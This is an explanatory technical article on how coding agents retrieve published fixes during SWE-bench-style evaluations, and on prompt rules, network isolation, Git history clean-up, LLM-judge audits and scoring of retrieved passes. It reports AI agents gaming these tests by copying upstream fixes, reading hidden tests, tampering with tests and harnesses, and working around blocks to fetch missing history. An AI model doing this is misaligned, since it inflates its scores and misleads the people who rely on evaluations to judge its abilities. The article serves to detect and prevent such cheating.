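Default instructions often leave open whether an agent may look up the published fix. The prompt of mini-swe-agent, a simple harness that many researchers use, gives the model the role of a software engineer and lets it use any tool in the environment and install others. It forbids changes to tests and configuration files but has no rule about looking up the fix.

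Adams and colleagues added such a rule to SWE-Bench Pro prompts. One sentence told the agent not to cheat by using online solutions or task-specific hints, or by copying solutions from other branches, tags or logs. In early tests, this reduced retrieval but didn't end it, so the lack of a rule was not the only cause in their model. They give no figures and tested a version of the model that was especially prone to retrieval, so the result doesn't show how well the sentence would work on other models.

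Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test at NVIDIA, reported in *Shortcutting the Fix*. They tested three open models on the 300 SWE-bench Multilingual tasks, with later commits removed from the images. They varied the network access and the prompt, with three runs per task in each condition. The default prompt was mini-swe-agent's. The stricter one added instructions to write an original solution and not to consult the upstream project, other parts of the Git history, local copies or the model's memory of the fix. It also included a warning that any solution would be discarded if the agent sought outside help.

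The same three models then read each trajectory and decided by majority vote whether the agent had attempted a shortcut and whether the shortcut had succeeded. The table gives their verdicts. An "aided pass" is a run that passed after a successful shortcut, including recall from training.

| Model | Prompt | Network | Runs with an attempt (%) | Aided passes (% of runs) | Resolve rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
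| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Default | Open | 60.7 | 35.7 | 80.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Default | Blocked | 58.7 | 15.2 | 71.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Strict | Open | 14.2 | 2.9 | 73.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Strict | Blocked | 13.7 | 3.3 | 73.1 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Default | Open | 84.7 | 63.9 | 87.7 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Default | Blocked | 83.3 | 18.6 | 75.1 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Strict | Open | 9.8 | 2.9 | 75.3 |
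| GLM-5.3-Flash | Strict | Blocked | 9.4 | 2.9 | 75.0 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Default | Open | 90.1 | 72.1 | 89.6 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Default | Blocked | 91.0 | 26.3 | 76.9 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Strict | Open | 13.8 | 5.7 | 76.9 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Strict | Blocked | 13.2 | 6.6 | 79.0 |

Blocking the network hardly changed how many runs attempted a shortcut, but every attempt to reach the upstream project then failed. Almost all the shortcuts that still succeeded came from memory rather than a runtime leak. The strict prompt reduced the number of attempts. With the network open, it brought each model's resolve rate to within about two points of the rate with the default prompt and the network blocked, so for these models the instruction removed about as much of the inflated score as blocking the network did.

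The same models also searched for the fix on DeepSWE, although its tasks are original. With the default prompt, between 55.5% and 89.1% of runs contained an attempt, but no more than 7.7% were aided passes. Because the models searched so often and gained so little, the searching looks more like a habit than a response to a known leak. The strict prompt cut the share of runs with an attempt to between 0.9% and 10.3%.

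These attempt rates can't be compared with Gui's results. Ludwig and colleagues told their judges to count listing the repository's whole history as an attempt, but Gui treats that as honest work. They also counted recall when the model acted on it, which Gui excludes.

The strict prompt may have been less effective than the table suggests. Two of the researchers checked Qwen3.8-Flash-Next's runs on 100 tasks. They gave priority to tasks whose results differed between conditions, so the rates they found don't apply to the whole benchmark. With the network open, they found successful shortcuts in 88 runs under the default prompt and 33 under the strict one, while the judges found 91 and 10. The strict prompt greatly reduced shortcuts by either count, but the researchers found over three times as many remaining as the judges did. Recall is especially hard to judge, since a model told not to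 use its memory may still use it without mentioning it.

The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the rule from that of the threat to discard the solution. Still, the large drop in attempts indicates that the lack of a clear rule was a major reason these three models searched. They may still have learned the habit in training, because an instruction can suppress a habit wherever it came from.

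Adams and colleagues consider an explicit rule against cheating useful even when an agent breaks it. If the prompt defines cheating, the agent's developers cannot blame an unclear task, and an evaluator can fairly penalise a run that breaks the rule.

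## How can an auditor tell a retrieved fix from a derived one?

Before penalising a run for copying, an auditor has to check what the agent read, because a retrieved fix and a derived one may be identical. The basic test is whether that material was already in the project's history at the base commit. An agent may read older commits as part of ordinary work, but taking the fix from a later one is retrieval.

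### Telling past from future

*FrogNano* turns this test into rules for a language model that judges trajectories from SWE-bench Verified. The judge weighs four kinds of evidence, in this order:

1. The date of the commit that the agent opened. If it is earlier than the date of the base commit, the agent was reading the past.
2. The form of the request. An agent that asks for a file as it stood just before a given commit is usually recovering code from before a bug appeared.
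3. The ordinary history listing. It starts at the base commit, so every commit in it is an ancestor.
4. Issue numbers in the commit message. A number lower than the task's own is weak evidence that the commit is older.

Issue numbers are weak evidence of whether a commit is newer than the task, because a project may number its bugs and its pull requests separately. SWE-bench names its Django tasks after GitHub pull requests, while Django's commit messages cite tickets in Trac, a separate system. In a run on the task django-14122, the agent looked up a commit that cites ticket 14357. The higher number makes the commit look newer than the task, but it was already in the ordinary history listing.

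Dates can mislead too, because Git by default shows when a developer wrote the change, not when the project merged it. The form of the request can also mislead. In the six-commit example, a request for the version of a file just before release commit F returns the version in E, which contains the fix. The order in *FrogNano* makes sense for a judge that has only the trajectory, which often includes dates. An auditor who still has the task image should have Git check whether the commit is an ancestor of the base commit, which avoids both errors.

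### Detection methods and their errors

Searching trajectories for suspicious commands and addresses takes little compute but produces many false alarms. *FrogNano* uses such a search as a first stage to detect both test tampering and retrieval. The search flagged 546 of 2,499 runs, and the language-model judges upheld 31, so about 94% of the flags were false alarms. For example, downloading a sample project linked in the bug report triggers the same rule as downloading the fix.

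A keyword search also misses sources that its designers did not list. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit at Scale AI of 3,810 passing runs on five benchmarks. On a robot-modelling task, three models found the same reference description in different repositories, so a search for one repository's address would have missed the others.

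Another method is to ban the commands that show history. The CodeArts Model Team blocks `git log` and `git show` where the agent's settings allow it (*Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs*, 2026). Where they don't, the team searches the finished trajectory and fails any passing run that used either command. This treats agents unequally, because an agent whose command is blocked can carry on with the task, while an agent that is able to run the command fails for using it.

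The run on django-14122 shows that the ban can fail a run for ordinary work and can also miss a retrieved fix. The agent used `git log` to look up an old commit, and the rule would fail the run for that. Later the agent requested the task's own pull request from GitHub, received the developers' diff and submitted almost the same code. A search for the two history commands would not detect that request, though the CodeArts team separately forbids web retrieval.

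Figures in *The Verification Horizon* suggest how many legitimate passes a ban on commit history could eliminate. The Qwen team reviewed its Qwen-Turbo model's behaviour on training tasks, after removing later commits and disabling the network for tasks that did not need it. Overall, the model resolved the task in 59.99% of runs.

| Behaviour | Runs showing it (%) | Resolve rate of those runs (%) | Difference from all runs (points) |
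|---|---|---|---|
| Searching the repository's history | 21.11 | 56.55 | −3.44 |
| Tampering with the tests | 3.69 | 47.29 | −12.70 |
| Tampering with the evaluation harness | 8.25 | 41.47 | −18.52 |
| Overfitting to visible tests | 30.00 | 51.62 | −8.37 |
| Shaping the patch to suit the evaluator | 8.78 | 56.39 | −3.60 |
| Retrieving a solution artifact | 4.32 | 72.34 | +12.35 |
| Looking up an external fix | 7.03 | 61.69 | +1.70 |

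Agents searched the history in about a fifth of runs and gained no visible advantage from it. If all those runs had used a banned command, the CodeArts rule would have turned 11.9% of all runs from passes into failures (21.11% × 56.55%), lowering the resolve rate from 60% to 48%, even though the team had already removed the later commits. Runs that retrieved a solution were much rarer but had a much higher resolve rate, so counting suspicious behaviour is a poor way to estimate its effect on scores. These are only associations, and agents may search more when a task is hard, in which case the table understates how much a successful lookup helps.

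Auditors can also measure how closely the patch matches the reference fix. This produces false alarms for small bugs such as the page-count error, and it can also miss copying. On a task from Ansible, GPT-5.6 opened the commit with the fix and submitted a nearly line-for-line copy with different comments, quotation marks and layout. Luo and colleagues found that the two shared 78% of their identifiers, such as variable and function names, but their text was only 45% similar. A threshold of 50% text similarity would have missed this copy. Luo's team compares the patch with what the agent viewed and uses the score only to support other evidence. This is a better use of similarity because it connects what the agent read to what it submitted.

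Language-model judges can consider the whole trajectory, including what each command returned. In the audit by Luo and colleagues, one judge gives a verdict and a second tries to overturn it. If they disagree, another model decides. This changed 7.9% of the verdicts. Judges still raise false alarms, most often by mistaking an old commit for a later one, according to the instructions in *FrogNano*. Knowing that a run passed might also sway a judge, so Cursor hid the result from its auditor.

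Judges can miss retrieval too. Adams and colleagues found them highly effective at flagging specific kinds of cheating, but note that judges catch only the kinds their designers know about. Under the strict prompt, the judges that Ludwig and colleagues used also found far fewer shortcuts than the researchers did.

### How well judges agree with people

Few teams have checked their judges against human reviewers. Two of the researchers on Luo's team independently labelled 39 runs. They agreed on whether the pass was legitimate in 34 cases (87.2%). That is less impressive than it looks, because agreement by chance can be high when most runs get the same label. The usual correction is

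κ = (p − c) / (1 − c)

where p is the observed agreement and c is the agreement expected by chance. The team reports a κ of 0.25, which implies that chance alone would have produced agreement in about 83% of cases. One reviewer was consistently harsher than the other, so they seem to have drawn the line in different places rather than made random mistakes.

The reviewers agreed on 31 runs when they used three labels, which also separated deliberate cheating from other undeserved passes. The automated judges gave the same label as the reviewers on all 31. This is encouraging, but it leaves out the eight runs that people found hardest to classify. Even on the easier runs, a perfect result in so small a sample is compatible with an error rate of nearly 10%.

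*FrogNano* reports 93.02% agreement (κ = 0.746) among three language models, but the models may share blind spots. Its totals are also inconsistent. It gives the rate of confirmed attempts as 2.5% in one place and 3.07% in another, but its counts, 31 of 2,499, give 1.2%. It also reports that no attempt affected a result, yet presents the passing run on django-14122 as a confirmed case that could have affected one.

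### What an audit has to record

An agent may try to find the fix and fail, so an audit should record attempts and successes separately. The judge in *FrogNano* decides whether a behaviour was present and whether it could plausibly have changed the grade. If an agent searches for the task's issue number and the search returns nothing, the behaviour is present but ineffective.

Luo and colleagues have a similar category for runs in which trying to retrieve the fix did not produce the pass, for instance because something blocked the attempt, but they class these runs as unearned passes. That seems wrong for measuring repair, because if the block held and the agent then worked out the fix, the pass reflects the ability the benchmark is meant to measure.

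An agent may also open a later commit that contains the fix and then write an unrelated patch. To show that the agent used what it saw, an auditor needs evidence linking the fix to the agent's patch, such as a distinctive name that appears in the patch only after the agent read the fix, or a comment in which the agent says it is following the upstream code.

The remaining distinction is intent. Luo and colleagues call a pass unearned if it does not reflect the ability the task is meant to test. They call it a violation only if the trajectory also shows a concrete way of cheating, a deliberate choice to use it, and an actual or intended effect on the grade. The table gives their results for SWE-Bench Pro. Within each company's models, they compared tasks the models had passed, and counted a task as a violation if any passing attempt was one.

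| Model | Passed tasks compared | Violations | Other unearned passes | Total unearned (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 12 | 0 | 24.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 36 | 0 | 73.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 4 | 0 | 11.1 |
| GPT-5.1 Codex | 104 | 2 | 29 | 29.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 71 | 2 | 70.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0 | 4 | 4.2 |

An auditor who counts only violations would find almost none for GPT-5.1 Codex, but nearly 30% of its passes were unearned. The unearned passes that weren't violations did not necessarily involve retrieval, since the category also covers faults such as incomplete work that the tests accepted. The models' results are hard to compare because the team did not give them all the same access to Git history and the network, and because Opus 4.7 had three attempts per task while the others had one.

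Intent matters for judging how a model behaves, and Gui's severity levels serve a similar purpose. It doesn't matter for the resolve rate, because an agent that copies a fix it found by accident has not shown that it can repair the bug. Auditors also have to infer intent largely from what the agent writes, so an agent that explains little may get the milder label.

### Five invented trajectories

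In the table-exporting library, for example, the base commit is C, the fix is E, and the correct repair rounds the number of pages up.

Suppose an agent looks through the export file's history and opens the commit that introduced the page count. It sees that the developer assumed every page would be full, exports 25 rows to confirm the bug, and rounds the count up. Every commit it read is an ancestor of C, so the fix is derived, although a ban on history commands would fail the run.

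Another agent searches the whole repository for the issue's title, opens E, says it is the official solution and copies the changed line. The trajectory shows access, use and intent, so this is a retrieved fix and a violation.

In a harder case to classify, an agent writes the correct line, tests it with 25 rows, and only then opens the merged pull request to compare, submitting its patch unchanged. The auditor can rebuild the patch as it stood before the lookup and run the hidden tests on it. If the patch passes, the auditor can fairly count the fix as derived and record the lookup separately. If the agent had revised its patch after reading the pull request, and only the revised version passed, the auditor should count the fix as retrieved.

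Suppose an agent opens the file, remarks that version 1.5 rounds the page count up, and writes that line without looking anything up. This is recall from training, not a runtime leak. Luo and colleagues list unexpected knowledge as a warning sign but not proof of a violation, whereas Ludwig and colleagues count a pass that relies on recall as aided. An audit of runtime leaks should leave the pass in the score and report the suspected recall separately. These reports will miss some cases, because recall may leave no trace in the trajectory.

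The most disputed case is an agent that searches the web for how other programs split rows into pages, finds a rounding formula in an unrelated spreadsheet tool and adapts it. If the task allowed web searches, this resembles the image-rendering case that Adams and colleagues were unwilling to dismiss as cheating. But if the spreadsheet tool had copied its export code from the library after E, the agent would have found the reference fix in another place, so the auditor has to check where the borrowed code came from. If the task required an original solution, borrowing from an unrelated tool would break the rules, but it still wouldn't be copying the reference fix.

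### How to score a retrieved pass

An evaluator can fail a retrieved pass, exclude it or rerun the task. In the earlier example, an agent passes 80 of 100 tasks, 40 of them by copying, and would pass 70 with the leak closed. Leaving the copied passes in gives 80%, which is too high. Counting them as failures gives 40%, which is far too low, because the agent could have solved 30 of those tasks itself. Excluding them leaves 40 passes out of 60 tasks, or 67%.

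The score without the copied tasks is close to 70% only because this agent could have solved most of them itself. An agent that could solve only 10 of the 40 should score 50% but would still get 67%. Excluding the copied tasks gives an accurate score only if the agent would have done about as well on them as on the rest. It also leaves each model with a different set of tasks, which makes comparisons between models unreliable.

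The choice of rule can reverse a comparison. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen team trained Qwen-Turbo with and without a monitor that penalised suspicious lookups and other shortcuts. The next table applies each rule to the published SWE-bench Verified results. The middle row is the team's own measure, and the other two rows are derived from the team's figures.

| Treatment of flagged runs | Trained without monitor (%) | Trained with monitor (%) |
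|---|---|---|
| Leave passes in the score | 77.8 | 65.7 |
| Count passes as failures | 36.5 | 65.0 |
| Exclude all flagged runs | 75.2 | 66.4 |

The monitored model is 28.5 points better if flagged passes count as failures, and about 9 to 12 points worse under the other rules. The published figures can't show which model repairs more bugs unaided, because that depends on how many flagged tasks the unmonitored model could have solved without help. The team used the same monitor to guide training and to measure the result, so the trained model may have learned shortcuts that the monitor misses. The team tried to limit this by reviewing new trajectories and adding patterns during training.

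Rerunning in an environment without the leak gives the best estimate, but the evaluator should rerun every task. Suppose an agent solves a task honestly half the time and looks up the fix whenever it gets stuck. If the evaluator reruns only the flagged runs, the agent gets a second chance only when its first attempt failed, and its expected pass rate rises from 50% to 75%. The new runs need an audit too. After Luo and colleagues blocked the leak through Git on one SWE-Bench Pro task, the agent read a copy of a hidden test elsewhere in the image in one of seven new attempts.

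Reporting retrieval as a share of passes can also mislead, because a task drops out of the total if a model stops copying and fails it. Fable 5.1 passed 13 fewer of the compared tasks than Fable 5, and Fable 5 had cheated on 12 of those 13. Fable 5's violation rate was 73.5% across all the compared tasks it passed, but 66.7% on the 36 that both models passed. The change in tasks therefore explains about 7 points of the drop from 73.5% to Fable 5.1's 11.1%.

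If a rerun is too expensive, the evaluator can publish two resolve rates, one counting retrieved passes as successes and the other counting them as failures. As long as the audit is accurate and results vary little between runs by chance, the score without the leak should lie between the two.

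## How can future commits be removed from a repository?

To rerun a task without the leak, an evaluator needs a repository that doesn't contain the fix. They can delete everything outside the base commit's history or build a new repository from that history alone. In both cases, they need to check the repository before the agent starts.

### Cleaning the example repository

In the table-exporting library, C is the base commit, E is the fix, and the release tag `v1.5` points to F. Suppose the evaluator has cloned the library and made a local branch, `verify`, at F to confirm that the hidden tests pass with the fix in place. The table shows what each step of a full clean-up does.

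| Step | Can the agent still find E? |
|---|---|
| 1. Reset `main` to C and stay on that branch | Yes. `verify`, `origin/main` and `v1.5` all point to F, whose parent is E. |
| 2. Remove the remote | Yes. Git deletes `origin/main`, but `verify` and `v1.5` remain. |
| 3. Delete the other branches and the tags | Yes. `ORIG_HEAD` and the reflogs still contain F's ID. |
| 4. Delete `ORIG_HEAD` and other special references | Yes. The reflogs of `main` and `HEAD` still lead to F. |
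| 5. Expire every reflog entry | Yes. Nothing leads to E now, but Git can still open it by its ID. |
| 6. Prune without a grace period | No. Git has deleted D, E and F. |

Rajendhran describes almost the same sequence in *Preventing agents from cheating on our custom SWE-Bench*, a post from Superconductor, which builds private benchmarks from a team's own merged pull requests. On Superconductor's own code, 49 of 339 agent runs had retrieved the developers' solution. The company then added the clean-up and reran those tasks, and its audit of the new logs found no mention of the merge commit or of anything committed after the starting point. But Superconductor blocked GitHub at the same time, so the result doesn't show what the clean-up achieved alone. Two agents noticed that the history was incomplete and tried to download the rest, which an open network might have allowed.

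Git's documentation supports the order of the steps and explains how each can go wrong. According to the manual, removing a remote also removes its remote-tracking branches and settings, but not the tags that came with the clone. In the third step, it is safer to list everything under `refs/`, where Git keeps its ordinary references, stashes and notes, and delete all of it except `main`. A mirror clone from GitHub, which copies every reference, may also contain a reference for each pull request, including the one with the fix.

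`ORIG_HEAD` and `FETCH_HEAD` are outside `refs/`, so the evaluator has to delete them separately. According to its manual page, Git's garbage collection protects objects that can be reached from `refs/`, the reflogs or the index (the record of files staged for the next commit). `ORIG_HEAD` isn't on that list, so it should not save F from pruning. It is still worth deleting, because a leftover commit ID gives the agent an exact term to search for in the upstream project.

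The evaluator must expire the reflogs after the last reset, because every move of a branch writes a new entry. This must also happen before pruning, because Git keeps any object reachable from a reflog entry. The evaluator also has to override the default waiting periods and include every reflog, which `git reflog expire --expire=now --all` does.

The last step is to delete the unreachable objects. The command `git prune` deletes only loose ones, and according to its manual page, those inside packfiles will remain. A fresh clone normally keeps everything in a packfile, so `git prune` alone would leave E in place. *Code Isn't Memory* uses `git gc --prune=now`, which first repacks the reachable objects and then drops the rest. According to the manual, this can damage a repository if another process is writing to it, so the command belongs in the image build or at the very start of a run. It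 also skips any packfile marked to be kept.

### Four designs for the agent's history

**Pruning everything outside the base commit's history**, the procedure described above, suits existing images that are hard to rebuild. Gupta and colleagues did this for their cleaned SWE-Bench Pro images, recreating a single `main` branch at the original base commit.

*Code Isn't Memory* describes removing the fixing commit and its descendants. Taken literally, that rule would delete E and F but leave E′, the copy of the fix on the maintenance branch, because E′ does not descend from E. Keeping only C and its ancestors removes all three.

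Deleting every tag can break a build. Some projects use Git's `describe` command to calculate their version number from the most recent tag in the current commit's history. If release `1.4` has a tag on B, a build at C might have the version "1.4 plus one commit". Without the tag, the build may stop or report a meaningless version, and tests that check the version will fail for a reason unrelated to the agent's patch. Git can list the tags that point to C or its ancestors, so the evaluator can keep those and delete the rest. Some tags have their own message and date, so it's worth checking that nobody wrote the message after the base commit.

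**Replacing the history with a single new commit** is simpler. The default build script in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* deletes the Git folder and starts a new repository. This removes forgotten tags, reflogs and special references at once, along with any earlier commit that contains the answer.

If the repository's history is replaced with a single new commit, the agent can't find out when a line changed or why. The new commit has a different ID from the original, so tools that look for the original ID will fail, as will tools that need tags. By default, Git does not add files that match the project's ignore rules, even if the original project tracked them, so the script that creates the commit has to add those files explicitly. An agent may also find it odd that a project with years of code has a single commit.

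*SWE-Time* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how much past code can matter. It tests whether agents understand how a project changes over time. In one of its two tasks, the agent reads a bug report and has to name the commit that introduced the bug. On a 300-case subset, Claude Opus 4.8 got 62.0% right with the full past history, but 28.0% when the researchers removed the old code and left only the list of commits with their dates, authors and messages. The task is about history by design, so the drop surely overstates how much a typical repair would suffer without the old code. But developers often start repairing a regression by looking for the commit that introduced it.

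**Fetching only the base commit** leaves no future commits to delete. The evaluator creates an empty repository and fetches C from the server by its ID, with a depth limit of one. Git downloads C and its files, but not A, B, or E. C keeps its original ID.

A shallow clone can leave the fix in the repository because it downloads the newest commit on the default branch. In the example, that commit is F, whose files contain the repaired line. F stays in the store even if the evaluator then fetches C and switches to it. Some servers also refuse requests for a commit that no branch or tag points to, which may lead a builder to clone the full history. With a shallow clone, the evaluator still has to remove the remote and `FETCH_HEAD`, because Git can extend a shallow history whenever it can reach the upstream project.

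**Rebuilding the repository up to a cutoff** keeps only the earlier commits. Xiao and colleagues needed to keep those commits for their commit-finding task, because the correct answer is the full ID of a real commit. They made 631 such cases from 49 projects, each with a repository that ends around the time of the bug report. The history the agent has to search ranges from 26 commits in a case from curl, a program for transferring data, to 43,902 in one from Flutter, a toolkit for building apps.

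A, B and C keep their original IDs in the new repository because a commit's ID doesn't depend on anything that came later. An evaluator can get much the same result by fetching C without a depth limit, which also fetches all its ancestors.

For their other task, Xiao and colleagues removed Git entirely and gave the agent a plain folder of files. That task asks the agent to predict which automated checks a planned change would trigger, so it needs no history. In a repair benchmark, removing Git would also take away the agent's usual way to review its own edits.

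| Design | Past history | Original commit IDs | Tags for version tools | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prune everything outside the base commit's history | Kept | Kept | Evaluator can keep the older ones | Anything the clean-up misses stays in the store |
| Replace the history with one new commit | Lost | Lost | Lost | Removes evidence that a maintainer would have |
| Fetch only the base commit | Lost with a depth limit of one | Kept | Need separate copying | A remote left in place can restore the rest |
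| Rebuild up to a cutoff | Kept | Kept | Evaluator can copy the older ones | A badly chosen cutoff admits future commits |

Rebuilding from C and its ancestors seems the best choice for a new benchmark that puts the agent in a maintainer's position. It preserves as much as careful pruning does, and its mistakes are less harmful. If a pruning script misses a reference, the fix stays in the repository, whereas a rebuilding script that misses one leaves out something useful, and the evaluator will probably notice when a build fails.

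### Refusing to start a run that isn't clean

No evaluator should trust a clean-up command because it finished without an error. A stronger test compares two lists. Let S be the set of all objects that Git can read in the repository, and R the set of objects reachable from the base commit and from any older tags that the evaluator kept. The repository is clean if

S \ R = ∅

which means that nothing is in S that isn't also in R. Git can produce both lists: `git cat-file` has an option that covers every stored object, reachable or not, and `git rev-list` can follow the links from chosen commits. Before the last step of the clean-up, the difference contains D, E and F, along with the files and directories that those commits changed.

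This comparison also finds leftover objects that belong to no commit. Many builders apply the reference fix inside the task image to check that the hidden tests pass. If they stage the repaired file and then undo the change, the repaired contents stay in Git's object store as a loose blob. This can happen even in a repository with a single new commit, and a search for later commits would miss it. The comparison should therefore run last, just before the agent starts. If the builder has added a set-up commit on top of C, the list of permitted objects has to start from that commit instead.

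Xiao and colleagues check that each package for their commit-finding task contains the cutoff commit, that the next commit on the main line is inaccessible, and that the visible files match a recorded fingerprint. They also look for unintended references and traces of a shallow history. These checks are sensible, but testing for the next commit establishes less than comparing the whole store. In the example, that test would confirm that D is gone but would not detect a stray copy of E. The check for unintended references would catch E if a branch or tag still led to it, but not if E were unreferenced and not yet pruned.

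*Code Isn't Memory* compared three configurations of coding agents on 91 tasks from SWE-PolyBench and SWE-Bench Pro. After the clean-up, a script inspected the stored objects. If any belonged to a future commit, the script marked the repository as dirty and ended the run before the agent began. The check stopped 12 runs, four for each configuration. The paper says that the failures affected whole tasks whichever agent was due to run, which suggests that the clean-up failed on the same four tasks each time, or about 4% of the 91.

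Stopping a run reduces coverage, but here it did so equally for every configuration, so the comparison stayed fair. An evaluator should report the stopped tasks as environment faults and fix their images. Counting them as agent failures would lower every score for a reason unrelated to the agent's ability to repair code.

The check can't detect an answer in the permitted history. *Code Isn't Memory* searched 386 saved trajectories after the experiment and found five runs in which the agent had opened a past commit to a file that the reference fix also changes. These commits predated the base commit, so the clean-up had rightly kept them. The paper excluded all five runs, whether or not they had passed. This changed every reported figure by less than one percentage point and left the order of the configurations unchanged.

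Excluding those runs was cautious and harmless at that scale. But the criterion is too broad for general use, because an old commit can change the same file without containing the fix. Comparing the reference fix with older commits when choosing the tasks would be more precise.

### Submodules, nested repositories and shared stores

A submodule can still contain the fix after the outer repository has been cleaned. It has its own commits, references and reflogs, which Git usually keeps in a separate folder inside the outer repository's data, and pruning the outer repository does not remove them. The outer base commit records which submodule commit it uses, so the evaluator can treat that commit as the submodule's base and repeat the procedure there. Submodules can contain further submodules, and data for a submodule that the project has since removed may still be on the disk.

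This matters most when the bug is in the component. In the Flutter case in the set by Xiao and colleagues, the commit that introduced the bug changed only the file that names the version of Flutter's separately developed engine, so the faulty code was in the engine's own repository. If a project includes such a component as a submodule, the project's developers may fix a bug in it by moving to a newer version. The reference fix then changes only a commit ID in the outer repository, and the actual repair is in the submodule's history.

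Nested repositories are harder to find because the outer one may have no record of them. They include test projects with their own Git folders and clones that a builder left in a subfolder. An evaluator should search the whole image for Git data, including bare repositories, which have no working files and often no folder called `.git`. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* found a related mistake in PatchAgent, a vulnerability-repair system. PatchAgent keeps two copies of each project and deletes the Git folder from the one it patches, but not from the one that the agent's file-viewing tool reads.

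Pruning is also not enough for a repository that borrows objects from an alternate. The evaluator needs to copy the permitted objects into the repository's own store, remove the link, and block the agent's access to the alternate. Git's option for listing every stored object includes those in alternates, so the comparison above will reveal a forgotten link.

Git worktrees that share one object store can't be pruned to different base commits, so each task needs its own repository. Xiao and colleagues also build each project's packages one at a time so the history for one case can't end up in another.

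### Why every copy needs the repair

Correcting a build script doesn't clean the images that evaluators already have, so the comparison of stored objects should run each time a container starts. A new image can also still contain the fix, because images are built in layers and deleting a file in one layer doesn't remove it from the layer beneath. If a script clones the project in one layer and prunes it in the next, the agent sees a clean repository, but E is still in the image file. A harness that builds its own image from the lower layer will expose E. Cloning and pruning in the same build step avoids this.

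The clean-up must be applied to the images for every language, but SWE-bench's build code applied it only to Python projects. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* surveyed 13 other benchmarks and datasets and found that six keep the full Git history, with no clean-up. Three more distribute code as snippets or archives, so they have no Git history to leak, but a researcher who clones the original projects for an agent to work on will introduce the leak.

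Removing future commits matters at least as much in training environments. The same paper notes that developers increasingly reuse passing benchmark trajectories as training data, so a leak in a benchmark can affect later models, and cleaning the benchmark afterwards won't undo that training. The clean-up that the Qwen team reported for its training repositories corresponds to only the first three steps in the table. If a team stops there, the reflogs can still lead to the fix.

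## How can copies of the fix outside the repository be dealt with?

Cleaning a repository achieves little if the agent can download the project again. For tasks built from public bugs, the evaluator also has to restrict the network and keep other copies of the fix off the agent's machine. The evaluator can instead use tasks whose fix nobody has published, though most of these need some isolation too.

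### Three network policies

*On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* surveyed 13 benchmarks and datasets and found none that blocks network connections at the container or the firewall. SWE-bench and Multi-SWE-bench leave that decision to whoever supplies the harness. An evaluator has to restrict both the agent's web tools and the container's network access. Some evaluators only switch off the web tools, but an agent with a command line can still download files. A firewall around the container isn't enough either, because some harnesses offer a search tool that runs on the model developer's servers.

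The loosest policy is to block named code hosts. According to Rajendhran, Superconductor blocks GitHub's main site, its subdomains and the servers that deliver its files, but leaves everything else open so agents can install packages and read documentation. Adams and colleagues tried blocking GitHub and found that installing the agent and running the tests also depended on it. The block also kept agents from reading the source code of a project's dependencies, which they didn't want to discourage. They still judged it effective for the SWE-bench family, although agents then looked elsewhere on the web. Any blocklist has this weakness, because the evaluator has to think of every site that holds a copy.

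A stricter policy blocks all network access except to package registries, as in Cursor's strict harness. Jain calls it a "best-effort control". The agent can install a missing library or test tool, but it loses web search and most online documentation. The evaluator still has to block later releases of the project itself. One way is to use a private copy of the registry that contains only releases from before the base commit, which also stops the installer from choosing dependencies that didn't exist yet. Some registries expose more than others. Go's public module service delivers source code directly from public repositories, so allowing it undoes much of the benefit of blocking GitHub.

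The strictest common policy allows connections only to the model endpoint, the address through which the harness reaches the model. *DoGBench* (2026) tests whether agents can update a project's documentation. It adopted this policy after an audit found that 31% of runs on an earlier version had retrieved the original pull request, even though the benchmark had disguised the project's identity. If the harness runs outside the container and only sends commands into it, the container needs no network connection. *Same Model, Different Harness* (2026), a comparison of coding agents, cut its containers off from the network this way, including from package indexes.

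Without a registry, the task image has to contain every dependency before the run begins. This is difficult because an agent might reasonably want a library or tool that the image's builder didn't foresee. If the reference fix introduced a new dependency, the builder has to install that too, which gives the agent a small hint about the repair. The agent also can't look up how an unfamiliar library behaves, except by reading the installed copy.

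| Network policy | What can still leak | Legitimate work lost | Where dependencies come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block named code hosts | Later releases, mirrors, archives and any site missing from the list | Reading dependencies' source on the blocked hosts | Registries and other open sites |
| Allow only package registries | Later releases of the project, unless the evaluator filters them | Web search and most documentation | Registries |
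| Allow only the model endpoint | Copies in the image, and web tools that run on the developer's servers | All online reference material and new installations | The task image |

The endpoint-only policy is the safest of the three for a benchmark of old public bugs, because the evaluator has only one permitted address to check. The other two policies depend on the evaluator knowing what thousands of sites or packages contain.

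### Copies already on the machine

Blocking network access doesn't help if the agent can read a local copy of the fix. In an earlier version of the harness in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, the agent ran with full administrator rights and could read the folder that held each task's build scripts, reference fix and developers' tests. When the researchers recreated this set-up for a bug in the PHP programming language, the agent's first six actions all concerned that folder, and its edits were textually identical to the developers' fix. The paper recommends giving the agent and the grader separate storage and running the agent as an ordinary user.

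The fix can also leak through other agents' work. In the audit of the earlier *DoGBench*, a further 6% of runs copied from trajectories that other agents had left on a shared computer. The current version gives every run a fresh container.

For its SWE-bench Verified tasks, *Same Model, Different Harness* replaced the Git history with a single commit and hid other installed copies of the project, package caches, login credentials and stray patch files. Checks then confirmed that the agent had no administrator rights and could not make outside connections, and the run stopped if any check failed. For SWE-Bench Pro, however, the same study kept the upstream Git data that came with the images. Both agents in each comparison started from identical copies, but the comparison is fair only if they are equally likely to search the history. Blocking network access would not have stopped either agent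 from reading later commits in that history.

*RecreationWorld* (2026), in which agents rebuild a program from its running interface, also checks its restrictions from the agent's own account before each run. If the isolation fails, it declares the run invalid instead of lowering the model's score, which is right because a broken firewall is not evidence about the model's ability.

### Opening and closing the network by phase

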